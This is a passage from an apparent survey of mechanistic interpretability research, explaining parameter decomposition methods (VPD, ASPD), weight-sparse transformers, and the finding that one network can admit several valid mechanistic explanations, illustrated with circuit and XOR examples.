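The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, and the rest lowered it to 2.71. A more thorough search found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal wrecks the model. After 20 steps of searching, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and after 320 steps they differed by 40. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition but doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough enough search can exploit tiny interactions that don't belong in a useful explanation.

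The decomposition also needs a second network to estimate how important each piece is. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, this network has more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model they are explaining. Someone can study the pieces without understanding the second network, but to know which pieces matter for a given text, they have to trust its estimates or test the pieces themselves.

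### Six pieces or 150

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown," the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched in two ways for the pieces behind this prediction. The first search removed all the other pieces completely and found that six were enough. The second also required the prediction to hold under random and deliberately damaging changes to the unselected pieces, and it kept 150.

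| Probability of "her" | With 6 pieces | With 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All other pieces removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other pieces shrunk at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Other pieces shrunk to do the most damage | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. This explanation passes a fairly natural test, since the six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does. They leave out the pieces that favour other words and the pieces that counteract those.

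The easier test, which deletes pieces from a reduced model containing only the circuit, can miss something essential. Given the prompt "< u , v", the full model closes the angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the outputs of the relevant pieces of the third attention layer lowers this to 0.02, because the model still predicts a bracket but can no longer determine which kind. Doing the same to the second attention layer lowers it to 0.015. In the reduced model, however, deleting those second-layer pieces leaves the probability at almost 1, so an analyst using only that test would conclude that the layer didn't matter.

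Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many earlier searches for circuits have the same fault, because those searches removed everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. Their own larger graphs are still incomplete, and nobody could calculate the model's output from them alone. The graphs show only the main paths among the 150 pieces, and their connections are slopes, which can miss an effect where a curve is flat.

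### Larger models, one matrix at a time

In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai applied parameter decomposition to larger models by decomposing a single weight matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. They argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, and that the values passing through the model can narrow the choice. In their method, ASPD, each piece of the matrix switches on together with one learned feature. The pieces have to reproduce the matrix's immediate output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

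To test whether the pieces made sense, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. On pieces from Gemma-2-2B, it was right 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, which is the rate expected from guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues had used a similar test on their own small model and found VPD's pieces about as coherent as transcoder features, so VPD may not carry over easily to a single matrix in a larger model. Cao and colleagues also ran VPD themselves and may not have found its best settings.

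ASPD drops VPD's requirement that predictions survive the removal of unimportant pieces in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that it had mixed or harmful effects on their results. A score of 62% shows that a piece is active on related texts, but not that an explanation built from such pieces is complete. In the princess example, the six pieces formed two paths that were easy to follow but together gave a badly incomplete account.

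### Training with most weights at zero

Developers can train a model to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling an ordinary one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero. The triangle network suggests why this might reduce superposition. It needs five nonzero weights to store three features in two units, but with a third unit it could store each feature separately, using only three nonzero weights. A limit on nonzero weights therefore favours using more units, each storing fewer features.

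To test the idea, the researchers pruned a sparse model and an ordinary one with similar loss down to the smallest circuits that could still do each of several simple tasks. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by allowing it more connections. When they instead removed only the circuit from the model, performance dropped sharply. A circuit that passes both tests is enough to do the task, and the model can't easily do the task without it.

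*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) returns to explaining weights one at a time. It tests a sparse model trained on computer code and a matched pair of models, one sparse and one dense, trained on simple stories. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually. This is not true of the dense models, which include Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million parameters. Because a weight of zero needs no explanation, researchers can account for an even higher proportion of all the weights in the sparse models.

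These explanations describe specially trained models, which keep only some of an ordinary model's ability with language. Cynthia Rudin's advice to use a readable model from the start has the same drawback. The 2025 researchers tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. Training requires predictions to stay accurate when some layers come from one model and some from the other. This makes the two models more likely to represent things in similar ways, but matching values at the bridges don't prove that the layers in between follow the same steps.

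### Several explanations of one network

All three methods aim to find the mechanism behind a behaviour, which assumes that there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that the evidence, under stated assumptions, fits only one explanation.

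They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network had two hidden layers of three units, few enough to try every possible circuit and compare many interpretations. They found more than one answer at every stage:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without any errors.
- One circuit could have several interpretations, each consistent with the values of its units.
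- Several algorithms matched the network perfectly when the researchers intervened on its internal values.
- One algorithm could match the network in several different places.

An even smaller network shows how two interpretations can fit. Let f = relu(A + B) − 2 relu(A + B − 1), where A and B are each 0 or 1:

| Inputs | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
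| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One interpretation is that the first unit detects "at least one" and the second detects "both", and the output combines them as "at least one but not both". Another is that the first unit already encodes the answer, with 1 meaning "exactly one" and 0 or 2 meaning "not exactly one", and the rest of the network only passes the answer on. Both interpretations are correct for all four pairs of inputs.

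An intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose we give the network two zeros but set the first hidden unit to 2, the value it would have if both inputs were 1. According to the first interpretation, the output should be 1, since the units indicate "at least one" and "not both". According to the second, it should be 0. The network outputs 2, so the second interpretation fails if we count anything above 0.5 as 1. Méloux and colleagues used interventions of this kind, and in their networks more than one algorithm still passed all the tests.

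### The older problem and the new one

Two earlier problems look similar, but they leave different things undecided:

| Problem | What the analyst knows | What remains open | Would more data settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different weights, same function | The network's output for every input | The weights | No |
| Different networks, equally good fit | The outcomes for a limited set of cases | The function and the weights | Sometimes, but not if two inputs are always identical |
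| Different explanations, same network | Every weight and every output | Which description of the calculation is right | No |

In the first two problems, the analyst doesn't know which network to choose. Méloux and colleagues knew everything about their network and still could not choose between explanations of it. More than one explanation met the standards for a correct one, so the only remedies are to make the standards stricter or to accept several answers.

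Some of the differences are harmless in both the old and the new problem. Swapping two hidden units doesn't affect a connection-weight score, and relabeling true as false doesn't really change an interpretation. Méloux and colleagues were concerned with explanations that propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Parameter decomposition has no unique answer, because different parts can add up to the same sum. A weight of 7 could be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2. Researchers choose among the possible splits by preferring those with few active pieces, much as weight decay determined the weights of the two identical barometers. This preference selects one split, but it isn't evidence against the others.

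### Three replies

Some researchers respond by making the intervention tests stricter. The six-piece explanation of "her" passed the usual test but failed VPD's search for damaging combinations. But more than one explanation can pass a stricter test. Suppose the small XOR network contains two copies of its pair of hidden units and adds their results. If one input is 1, the first unit of either copy is enough to give the right answer, however much we shrink the other units. Two circuits therefore pass the strict test, and the best description is probably that either copy is enough, just as two identical barometers should tie in a fair ranking.

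Another possibility is to look for agreement between methods or repeated runs. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from five random starting points and matched each piece with the most similar piece from another run. The matched pieces had an average similarity of 0.48 in the directions they write in and 0.52 in the directions they respond to, where 1 means the same direction. Untrained pieces scored about 0.13. Transcoders trained layer by layer agreed more closely, at 0.81 for one type and 0.61 for the other, but the same kinds of transcoder split their features when the researchers made them larger. Agreement between runs can come from a bias that all the runs share, as with the fifty networks trained on one bus survey. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement.

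Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence. Cao and colleagues used ASPD to re-examine a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appeared only once. ASPD's training used no information about the circuit, but ASPD produced pieces for several of the circuit's known steps, including detecting repeated names. But the researchers knew which steps to look for, which makes a match easier to find.

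The last reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss as a pragmatic option, is to ask only that an explanation support correct predictions or successful changes to the network. Bushnaq and colleagues tried such a change on a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon. They altered the direction it writes in so that the model would always predict a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers also admit that they chose an easy case.

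Someone making an edit like this can measure the result directly, so it hardly matters whether another decomposition would have worked equally well. But an auditor who wants to be sure that a model's choice of pronoun depends only on the words in the sentence needs to rule out every other influence. The six pieces predict "her" with high confidence, but at least 144 others probably play some part too.
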